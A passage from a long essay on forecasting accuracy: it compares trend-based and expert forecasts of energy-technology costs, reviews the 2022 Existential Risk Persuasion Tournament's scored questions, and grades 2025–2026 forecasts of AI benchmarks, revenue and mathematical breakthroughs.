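| 10 years, correlated shocks | 37% | 8% to 169% | 10% |
| 20 years, independent shocks | 14% | 2% to 87% | 2% |
| 20 years, correlated shocks | 14% | 1% to 168% | 6% |

The match is weaker evidence because Farmer and Lafond chose the correlation of 0.63 to fit these same errors. When they estimated the correlation from the technologies' own histories, they got about 0.25, which did not fit. Still, one value had to fit the errors at all 20 horizons, and it could easily have failed. The 6,391 forecasts also overlap heavily, like the reruns of the Simon–Ehrlich bet. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by running the whole test on thousands of simulated data sets with the same overlaps.

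Beyond about 11 years, technologies improved slightly more slowly than forecast. There were far fewer forecasts at those horizons, but the method's forecasts for 2045 will probably be a little too optimistic.

Farmer and Lafond also forecast the price of solar panels, which was $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. From their figures, the median forecast for 2030 is about $0.15, with a 95% range from $0.02 to $1.13. They gave about a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. Almost none of the predictions for 2000 included ranges or probabilities like these.

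### Experts and models against the outcome

Specialists usually give probability forecasts through expert elicitation, a structured interview in which each gives a range as well as a best guess. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared such forecasts with forecasts from four methods based on Moore's and Wright's laws. They used six energy technologies, including nuclear power, and checked the forecasts against 2019 costs.

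CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* found that the trend methods did better than the experts. Their ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did, and their medians were closer to it for five of the six technologies. The experts generally gave narrower ranges, so overconfidence explains part of their worse performance.

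But the trend methods were also too pessimistic. For five of the six technologies, every approach produced a median forecast above the actual cost. Meng and colleagues suspect that new policies and growing markets had sped up progress across the whole energy sector. If so, the six results are closer to one or two independent tests, and the same methods could all be too optimistic if support for clean energy collapsed. Meng and colleagues warn against concluding that models usually beat experts.

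Large economic models did even worse. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections, from nine modelling teams, of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6% a year, and all were below 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year. The table shows the projections' scores under the skill formula used above for climate projections.

| Forecast for 2010–2020 | Fall per year | Cost in 2020, as a share of 2010 | Skill |
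|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Average of the 2,905 projections | 2.6% | 77% | 0.17 |
| Upper limit of the projections | 6% | 54% | 0.40 |
| Long-run trend | 10% | 35% | 0.67 |
| Actual | 15% | 20% | 1 |

The row for the long-run trend is a little unfair to the modellers because its 10% figure comes from data that include part of the decade being forecast. The trend was also harder to see in 2009 because solar prices had recently risen. A forecaster who looked back only five years might have predicted no fall.

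Some forecasters did extrapolate the trend at the time. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. In 2014, a company bid to supply power at 6 cents from a plant in Dubai, but a large desert plant is a poor test of a forecast about home systems. Way and colleagues cite a 2010 forecast for 2020 that used Wright's law and was far more accurate than any of the model or IEA projections they examined.

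Many of the economic models already contained Wright's law. These models calculate the cheapest mix of energy sources, and if building solar makes it cheaper, solar may grow faster in their results than anyone could build it. To prevent this, modellers used their judgment to limit how fast solar could grow and to set a floor on its cost. Real costs then fell below one floor after another. The modellers' mistake was in these added limits, each of which made solar look worse.

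Ajay Gambhir, who studies these forecasts, suggests a social reason for such caution in Quartz's *Is solar power getting cheaper*. Experts risk being "laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in ten years, which is equivalent to a fall of about 15% a year. But Gambhir also thinks there may be real limits to how far prices can fall. Solar prices rose in early 2021 when polysilicon, the main raw material, became expensive.

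### From the price of a panel to the cost of a transition

Way and colleagues used Wright's law, with error ranges like Farmer and Lafond's, to estimate the cost of replacing fossil fuels. They compared a fast transition that nearly eliminates fossil fuels by around 2050, a slow one that takes until about 2070, and an energy system that stays much as it is. They assumed that oil, coal and gas prices would fluctuate around a long-run average, because these fuels cost about the same as they did 140 years ago, adjusted for inflation.

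The fast transition had roughly an 80% chance of being cheaper than no transition, even without counting damage from climate change. The expected saving to 2070 was about $12 trillion if future costs are discounted at 1.4% a year and $5 trillion at 5%. The fast transition saves money because, under Wright's law, building more solar panels, wind turbines and batteries sooner makes them cheap sooner.

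The 80% deserves less confidence than the ranges for individual technologies. Farmer and Lafond could check thousands of cost forecasts, but nobody can do the same for a method that prices whole energy systems. Way and colleagues also had to assume how much of each technology the world would build. They had too little data to forecast the cost of electricity grids, so they kept the cost per unit constant. In their simulations, the world keeps building a technology even if it proves expensive. They call this a drawback, though it probably makes the fast transition look riskier than it would be.

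*The structure of technological learning* (2026) raises a more basic criticism, using the example of machines that make hydrogen from water. A forecaster has to decide whether experience in one country lowers costs in another, whether progress on one design lowers the cost of others, and whether installation gets cheaper along with the equipment. Different reasonable answers lead to quite different future costs, even with the same fall in cost per doubling. The error ranges in Way and colleagues' forecasts reflect past volatility and the shortness of the record, but not the uncertainty from these choices. The problem is most serious for new technologies. There is less to dispute about solar power's past, because it has decades of data from a world market.

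### Nuclear power

The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, two years before solar cells had their first practical use, on a satellite. By 2013 the price of solar panels had fallen by a factor of about 2,330, while electricity from new American nuclear plants had become two or three times as expensive.

Experts underestimated how far the cost of solar panels would fall, but they were too optimistic about nuclear power, which got more expensive. Farmer and Lafond, citing work by Mark Cooper, note that for several decades forecasts of nuclear power's cost in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three. So a general tendency towards pessimism can't explain the experts' record.

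A trend line at least gets the direction right in both cases, because the method doesn't require costs to fall. In one 20-year series from Farmer and Lafond's data, nuclear costs rise with a drift of +0.13 and an *s* of 0.22. Extending that series ten years with the simple formula gives a median of 3.7 times the starting cost, but the 95% range runs from about 0.7 to 20 times, which is too wide to help anyone decide whether to build a reactor. And in the 1950s, when governments were making their first big decisions about nuclear power, there was no trend to extend.

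Reactors also became safer, so part of the cost increase paid for a better product. Farmer and Lafond mention the same difficulty with televisions, which improved so much that a price per set means little.

### Costs are steadier than construction

Trend lines have done worse at predicting how much of a technology people will build. Farmer and Lafond extended the growth of solar energy, which had been 42.5% a year from 1983 to 2013, to see when it would supply 20% of the world's energy. If *t* is the number of years and total energy use grows by 2.6% a year,

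0.0022 × 1.425^*t* = 0.20 × 1.026^*t*

The solution is 13.7 years, which gives 2027. This won't happen, because solar is well behind the extrapolated path. It supplied just over 8% of the world's electricity in 2025, according to pv magazine, and electricity accounts for about 40% of energy use by Farmer and Lafond's estimate, so solar's share of all energy was around 3%. The extrapolated share for that year was about 8%.

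Farmer and Lafond presented this as a rough illustration, without error estimates, to answer people who thought solar could not grow fast enough to matter. They compared it with an IEA scenario, described as a high one for renewables, in which solar would supply 16% of electricity in 2050. The trend line was too high, but the IEA scenario will almost certainly prove too low. Solar already supplies about half that share, and by 2024 the IEA expected it to be the largest source of electricity by 2033, as Evans and Viisainen (2024) report in *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals*.

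Trend lines can fail badly. Anyone who extended nuclear power's growth in 1980 would have expected far more reactors than the world has now. New technologies usually follow an S-shaped curve, growing exponentially at first and levelling off later, and it is hard to tell from the early growth where the curve will level off. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, identifies biases in the standard ways of fitting these curves and proposes giving a range of probabilities instead.

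### Were the famous trends picked after the fact?

Although it is easy to find a straight line on a graph of solar prices now, it is harder to tell whether a forecaster in 1980 could have known that solar power was a better bet than nuclear power.

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power, crude oil, sugar and maize. They chose which to drop using each technology's full history, including the years that the hindcasts were supposed to predict, which a forecaster in the past could not have done. The results therefore show how accurate the method is for technologies that turned out to improve, and may overstate its accuracy when nobody yet knows which technologies those are.

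Luck can't account for most of the improvement. If none of the 66 technologies had really been getting cheaper, only about seven should have passed the test, which had a 10% false positive rate. Farmer and Lafond also repeated their analysis on random halves of the 53 technologies and got similar results.

The larger bias probably comes from how technologies got into the database. Researchers included whatever technologies had available cost data, and people are more likely to keep careful records of a product that is becoming cheap and important. In the database, 80% of technologies improved, but Way and colleagues believe that inflation-adjusted costs have stayed roughly constant for the vast majority of technologies, as they have for minerals and carbon capture. Using 80% as a base rate for new inventions would be far too optimistic.

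Once a trend is established, though, it is evidence. Solar prices had been falling for decades by 2010, and forecasters who published their extrapolations around then did not need hindsight to see the trend. Forecasting is difficult in the first ten or twenty years, when there are few data and several technologies look equally promising.

One possible solution is to ask experts about something they know better than future prices. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method in which engineers rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation must be customized. Researchers then look up how fast costs fell for technologies with similar ratings. Solar panels are simple and nearly identical everywhere, so their costs should fall quickly, while costs should fall more slowly for a large reactor that engineers adapt to each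 site. When researchers checked the method against solar panels, onshore wind and solar thermal plants, its projected cost ranges overlapped 83% to 100% of the actual costs.

Those researchers and the engineers already knew how solar and wind had turned out. The new geothermal designs are a better test because their costs are still unknown.

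## The 2022 tournament on existential risk

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected probability forecasts on AI and clean energy. About half of the participants were superforecasters, who had earned the title by predicting mostly political and economic events a few months ahead. Their results give some idea of how well that skill carries over to forecasting technology two or three years ahead.

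The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October. The main questions were how likely AI, nuclear war, disease or something else was to kill at least a tenth of humanity, or all of it, by 2100. Nobody can score most of those answers for decades, so the organizers added dozens of questions with earlier dates, on subjects from AI benchmarks to malaria deaths.

The institute reports 169 participants, but its posts differ on how many were superforecasters and how many were experts. Hadshar, writing about forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while Williams, writing about the disease questions, reverses those numbers. Williams is almost certainly right, because 89 superforecasters completed the opening survey, according to the same post.

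The institute chose the experts from about 500 applicants, some of whom it had found through organizations that work on existential risk. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Experts who volunteer to spend four months discussing existential risk may think differently from others in their fields, and Williams warns against treating them as a representative sample.

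### Four months of debate

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes the procedure in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts and revised their answers. The organizers then merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, and everyone revised again. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and had a last chance to update. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants typically spent dozens of hours on the process and together wrote more than five million words of explanation.

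The institute set money aside to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030 based on a proper scoring rule. A bonus for being right about 2100 would motivate hardly anyone, so on the long-run risks the institute rewarded people for predicting what superforecasters and experts would say. Karger's group tested this kind of reward on 1,500 members of the public, using questions whose answers would soon be known. People rewarded for predicting superforecasters' answers did about as well as people paid for accuracy, and both groups did better than people with no incentive.

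The debate changed few minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they run little risk of soon being embarrassed by an outcome. The format probably didn't help either. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* remembered hastily written notes and waits of more than a week for a reply. Karger thought some of the discussions were excellent and others were like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". According to one of the commenters, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

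### Too cautious about AI

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. Other accounts give a total of 59 questions, probably because they count a question with several dates only once. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to four AI results that later happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
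|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition-style mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average probability | 9.7% | 24.6% |
| Brier score | 0.82 | 0.58 |

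The last row treats each group as one person answering four yes-or-no questions. Both groups scored much worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, and the superforecasters' score was the worse of the two.

All four events happened, though, so a higher probability always earned a better score. An enthusiast who gave 90% to every claim about AI progress would have scored 0.01. The four questions can therefore show that a group was too cautious, but not whether it could tell likely advances from unlikely ones.

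The Olympiad, an annual contest for secondary-school students, produced the biggest surprise. *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by the research organization Epoch AI, argues that the result was partly luck. Experimental models from Google and OpenAI solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Epoch AI judged those five no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was far beyond any system at the time. With one more hard problem in that year's contest, the models would probably have won silver instead. Even then, the forecasts would have been only a year closer to correct, because several systems got a perfect score in July 2026, as *Hurtling through 2026* reports.

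The forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By then, according to notes quoted by Hadshar, one team had observed that AI researchers were reaching milestones faster than expected, and another had warned that most of its members "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI". As with the International Energy Agency's solar forecasts, knowing about earlier underestimates did not prevent new ones.

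### Too hopeful about hydrogen and carbon capture

Both groups were too optimistic about two clean technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Direct air capture, which uses machines to remove carbon dioxide from the air, removed 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000, which were 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

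The errors on hydrogen were proportionally much smaller. In a new industry like air capture, a few large plants can greatly change the total, so forecasters who expect plants to open on time can easily be wrong by a large factor. The air capture question is therefore a harsh test of anyone's judgment about the technology itself.

The experts expected more change than the superforecasters did on all six questions, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about clean energy. The institute compared superforecasters with specialists in each question's field, so the experts on the two subjects were largely different people. AI specialists may have been right to expect fast progress because they knew their subject, and climate specialists may have been wrong for unrelated reasons.

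The same group of superforecasters made errors in both directions, which general optimism or pessimism about technology can't explain. A better explanation may be weak discrimination. Someone who can't tell which technologies are about to take off will sensibly predict moderate progress for all of them, which is too little for the fast ones and too much for the slow ones.

### Experts, the public and simple rules

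Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts in their own fields were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance from the 50th to the 57th percentile, and could easily be due to chance.

Overall equality is compatible with the superforecasters doing much worse on AI, because only four of the 38 questions were about AI. Under a simple average of Brier scores, scoring 0.24 worse on each of those four is cancelled by scoring about 0.028 better on each of the other 34. The institute used standardized scores, so this is only an illustration.

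Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That would put a typical member of the public at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. The participants were skilled compared with this baseline, though the public had probably spent much less time on the questions.

Individual participants failed to beat two much simpler methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many questions concerned rare events that did not happen, such as attacks with biological weapons, or quantities that change slowly. A prediction of no change is hard to beat on such questions. It must have done badly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose a lot, but there were too few of those questions to affect its average much.

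The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, a difference that would move someone from the middle of the field to about the top sixth. There was weak evidence that the median was more accurate than a forecast of no change, but it was not more accurate than extrapolating the trend.

To see why combining forecasts helps and where it stops helping, suppose that every forecaster makes the same shared error *b*, plus an independent personal error with a standard deviation of *s*. If *n* people's forecasts are averaged,

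expected squared error = *b*² + *s*²/*n*

If forecasters share an error of 10 percentage points and each also has a personal error of 20, one forecaster is typically off by about 22 points. The average of 30 forecasters is off by about 11, and the average of a million is off by 10. A median behaves similarly. Adding more superforecasters would therefore not have corrected the AI forecasts if most superforecasters shared the same mistaken assumptions.

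### Four surprises or one?

If the four AI outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would give a chance of 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023, or about 1 in 32,000, that all four would happen. The experts' probabilities would give about 1 in 500. Assuming independence, the results therefore favour the experts' probabilities by 65 to 1.

But the outcomes were closely related. Improvements in language models that raise scores on mathematics problems also tend to raise scores on reading tests. At the opposite extreme, if an Olympiad gold guaranteed the other three outcomes, the chance of all four would be the chance of the gold, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The results would then favour the experts by less than 4 to 1. The right figure is somewhere between the two extremes.

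Even an outcome given a 2.3% chance doesn't prove much on its own when it happens. If the 38 questions amount to about ten independent subjects, a perfectly calibrated forecaster has a 21% chance of at least one surprise that large, and readers tend to notice the subject where it occurred.

The forecasters' assumptions about spending are further evidence that they made a real mistake about AI. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the growth they expected in spending on AI training with Epoch AI's estimates. Superforecasters expected spending to grow by 6.4% to 11% a year, while Epoch AI estimated 34% to 91%. Over three years, spending would multiply by 1.2 to 1.4 at the superforecasters' rates and by 2.4 to 7 at Epoch AI's. Anyone who expected so little growth would probably underestimate progress on every benchmark. The experts also expected low growth, of 5.7% to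 19.5% a year. This assumption may therefore help explain why both groups were too cautious, but it does little to explain why the superforecasters were more cautious than the experts.

### Accuracy and fear of catastrophe

The organizers hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to trust. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% and 0.38%.

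The settled questions gave almost no help in judging the long-run forecasts. The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and disease. Karger thinks this may reflect a belief that the world is fragile, though some people may be too gloomy or too cheerful about everything. Their outlook had no clear connection with their accuracy, much as Tetlock had found with his boomsters and doomsters.

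One reason is that people who disagreed about 2100 often agreed about the next few years, and forecasters who give the same answers get the same scores. Karger and colleagues found that those most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones.

A short record also makes weak relationships hard to detect. Suppose that half of the variation in participants' accuracy scores came from luck. A true correlation of 0.2 between accuracy and risk estimates would then appear as about 0.14, just below the roughly 0.15 needed for statistical significance with 169 people. The result is therefore better evidence against a strong relationship than against a weak one.

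Before any outcomes were known, the institute found that participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of every risk. This is weak evidence for the sceptics, because predicting a group's opinion well is useful only if the group is right. On the Olympiad question, for example, someone rewarded for matching the superforecasters would have done best by answering 2.3%.

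The long-run probabilities may also depend on how the institute asked for them. In its survey of the public, asking for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages lowered the estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. An institute employee expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, who had thought more about the subject or were more used to probabilities. Nobody had tested this, so the difference between 3% and 0.38% may be less meaningful than it looks.

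### The questions due in 2030

The next large group of questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that there is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%.

A "yes" would be much stronger evidence than a "no", because both groups thought "no" much more likely. Someone who began undecided between the groups should become 90% confident in the experts' figure after a "yes", but only 52% confident in the superforecasters' figure after a "no". The experts' figure also comes from just five people, and the question depends on one philosopher's opinion.

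Participants also forecast when a single AI system would pass a demanding set of tests, including a two-hour Turing test with judges who try to expose it as an AI, and learning a difficult Atari game from no more than 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% range of 2035 to 2120. The nine AI experts who answered had a median of 2046 and a range of 2029 to 2100. If such a system appears in 2030, the superforecasters' penalty under the interval score would be 185 and the experts' would be 71. For any date from 2035 to 2100, the penalties would be 85 and 71, because the experts' range is narrower.

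The 2030 questions on hydrogen and air capture can show whether the forecasters were wrong about these technologies or only about their timing. If hydrogen costs $4.50 by then, the superforecasters' 2024 forecast was at most six years early. If it still costs more than $7, they misjudged how fast it could get cheaper. These questions, along with others on global temperature, solar and wind power, and disease, will also test the forecasters on subjects that don't all depend on language models.

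Questions that can be answered by 2030 are unlikely to settle the argument about whether AI threatens humanity. In a later study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, some of whom put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and others at 0.12%. The group looked for questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the best question they found would be expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. One of the strongest was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would conclude that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance and said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%.

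## Forecasts of AI progress in 2025 and 2026

People have predicted human-level AI for decades, and many of the dates they gave have passed without it. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found that experts' then-current predictions closely resembled earlier ones that had already failed. This gave readers little reason to trust the experts, though it did not show that the new predictions were wrong.

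AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes four larger surveys, from 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, that have since asked AI researchers for probabilities. Their main question is when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that the 2023 respondents typically gave this a 50% chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than the 2022 respondents had. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports an earlier shift in the other direction. In a separate 2019 survey, researchers who had also answered in 2016 moved their combined forecast from 2062 to 2076.

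The 2023 respondents also estimated when all human labour would be automated, and their median was 2116. That is 69 years after their median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Employers may be slow to adopt new machines, but so long a delay is hard to reconcile with such an advantage. Nobody can score either forecast yet, so forecasts for 2025 and 2026 are a better test of accuracy.

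### 421 forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI to the public, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 (Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Every question was optional, and most respondents heard about the survey through the site's newsletter or its posts on X. They expected much faster progress than the researchers in the larger surveys did. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

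The table uses results that Epoch AI published with the organizers. Annualized revenue is revenue at the current rate, scaled to a full year. The last column shows skill, calculated with the formula used for climate projections and "no change" as the baseline.

| Question | Value during the survey | Median forecast | Result | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.96 |
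| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.23 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 0.44 |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | −6.9 |

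The median forecasts for FrontierMath and RE-Bench were almost exactly right. Five of the seven results were above the median forecast and two were below, which is close to what unbiased forecasters would produce. The low skill on SWE-bench partly reflects a baseline that was hard to beat, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the top score from 55% to 71.7% while the survey was open. Some respondents still reasoned from the older figure.

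Some forecasters did not extend the existing trend in scores on Cybench, a hacking test. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores because they would attract scrutiny.

The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because its starting point was outdated. The survey's starting total of $4.7 billion included an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, and the correct total for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point, but revenue grew 4.8-fold.

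Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official rating of its models' danger in four areas. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings and dropped the fourth area, persuasion, from its framework. The medians for the three areas have a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. Since OpenAI sets its own ratings, respondents were partly forecasting a corporate decision.

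The survey provides a fairly direct test of whether people who expect fast AI progress forecast it more accurately. Respondents who expected machines to surpass humans by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The second group's slight advantage could easily be chance. Outlook explained little about accuracy, as with Tetlock's boomsters and doomsters. But 90% of respondents expected such machines by 2040, so the survey included hardly any real sceptics.

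### Experts and superforecasters on 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, has questioned a standing panel about AI since the summer of 2025. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry, superforecasters and members of the public. Its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what AI company leaders were warning about.

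AI progress soon outpaced several of those forecasts. The FrontierMath forecast in the table comes from *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and the coding forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The other forecasts and most of the outcomes come from Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI model completes at a given success rate, here 80%, where length is the time a skilled person needs.

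| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Experts: 55% by 2027, 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | Experts: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
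| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90bn by the end of 2026 | $100bn by July 2026 |

The coding result is imprecise because the test was small. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that it had only 15 problems, of which the new model, GPT-5.2, solved five. That score of 33% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. When the panel made its forecasts, the best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three. Todd gives a higher score, 53%, for the end of 2025, perhaps because the benchmark's problems change over time.

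Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. The panel's results fit this ranking. Experts and superforecasters usually gave similar forecasts, but where they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress, as they had in the 2022 tournament. Forecasts also varied widely within each group. The top quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% on the coding test by 2030, far above the median expert's 33%.

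Todd's comparison covers only a handful of measures, which Todd selected, and has no proper score. Todd is also a member of the panel and wrote a bullish article in March 2025 that critics dismissed as hype. But Todd openly acknowledges personal errors, including a forecast of 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026. The outcomes for three of Todd's five formal forecasts fell within the predicted ranges, and the other two were far above them.

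The date of the comparison is a larger problem. Todd published in October 2026, when many of the forecasts still had more than two months to run. A year-end forecast proves too low as soon as the actual figure passes it, but can't prove too high until the year ends, so underestimates show up first. Todd's own December revenue forecast of $225 billion may turn out to be an overestimate. The FrontierMath result isn't affected by this problem, because it passed a forecast for 2030.

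### A famous problem solved 28 years early

The largest error was about mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Their median estimate was about 2054, according to Todd. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that the work used up to 10,000 AI agents and many millions of dollars' worth of computing.

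Other groups expected a solution sooner, though not this soon, and their questions had different terms. LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially, by 2040. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) required the AI to work alone and the solution to be published in a peer-reviewed journal. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035 and a 26.5% chance of a solution before 2030. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027.

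A median of 2054 does not mean that the researchers ruled out 2026. If the chance of a solution had been the same every year, a 50% chance over 29.5 years would imply a chance over the first 1.75 years of

1 − 0.5^(1.75/29.5) ≈ 4%

Researchers who expected AI to improve gradually would have put the early chance even lower than 4%. Luck is an unlikely explanation for the proof. It could have explained a single success, but AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

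*Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes a more controlled sample of 49 open problems that mathematicians had graded by importance in advance. By the autumn of 2026, AI had solved five alone and five more with human help. The ten were 6 of the 22 problems graded "moderately interesting", 2 of the 18 "solid results", 1 of the 6 "major advances" and 1 of the 3 "breakthroughs". The numbers are small, but they don't suggest that AI could solve only minor problems.

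Some LEAP panellists expected an early solution to a Millennium problem, often because Google DeepMind's chief executive had said in January 2025 that the company and a team of mathematicians were within a year or a year and a half of solving one. Panellists who gave low probabilities mostly ignored or dismissed such statements. The solution came 20 months after his statement and from a different company, but his prediction was still much more accurate than the median researcher's forecast.

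### What company leaders predicted

Todd thinks company leaders were "only a little" too optimistic. In Todd's view, someone who expected anything they promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

Some of their best-known predictions failed. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and essentially all of it within twelve. *2025 in AI predictions* grades the 90% prediction false. That October, according to Webmatrices' *The Rolling Six Months*, Amodei said the prediction had come true "within Anthropic" and at a number of companies it worked with, which is a much narrower claim. Like Kurzweil's prediction that cables would disappear, Amodei's could be reinterpreted this way because it did not specify whose code counted or how to measure 90%.

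The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions about AI. By September 2026, five had been settled, and only one had come true, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four failures were Amodei's forecast about code and predictions by Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, by OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and by the scientist Geoffrey Hinton that AI would make radiologists obsolete.

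A list of attention-grabbing predictions will include many reckless ones, so a 20% success rate is weak evidence about company leaders in general. Todd's more favourable summary also depends on which statements one counts. Sceptics had a mixed record too. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, correctly predicted that no AI system would complete more than four of a list of difficult tasks by the end of 2025. But he also dismissed a July 2025 forecast by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, as "pure fantasy", and it turned out to be one of the few to predict the progress in mathematics.

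Todd's rule is also much more lenient than Mullins's 30% rule. It allows a six-month forecast to come true a year late, while Mullins's would allow a delay of less than two months. If a forecaster is always too early by a similar factor, readers can correct for it, as with the discriminating optimist. But if the actual time could be anywhere from one to three times the stated horizon, a lot of uncertainty remains, and for a longer forecast that uncertainty would span several years.

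The deadline for the most important company forecast has not yet passed. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to make this forecast testable and explains why its author doubts it.

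### AI 2027: a story with numbers in it

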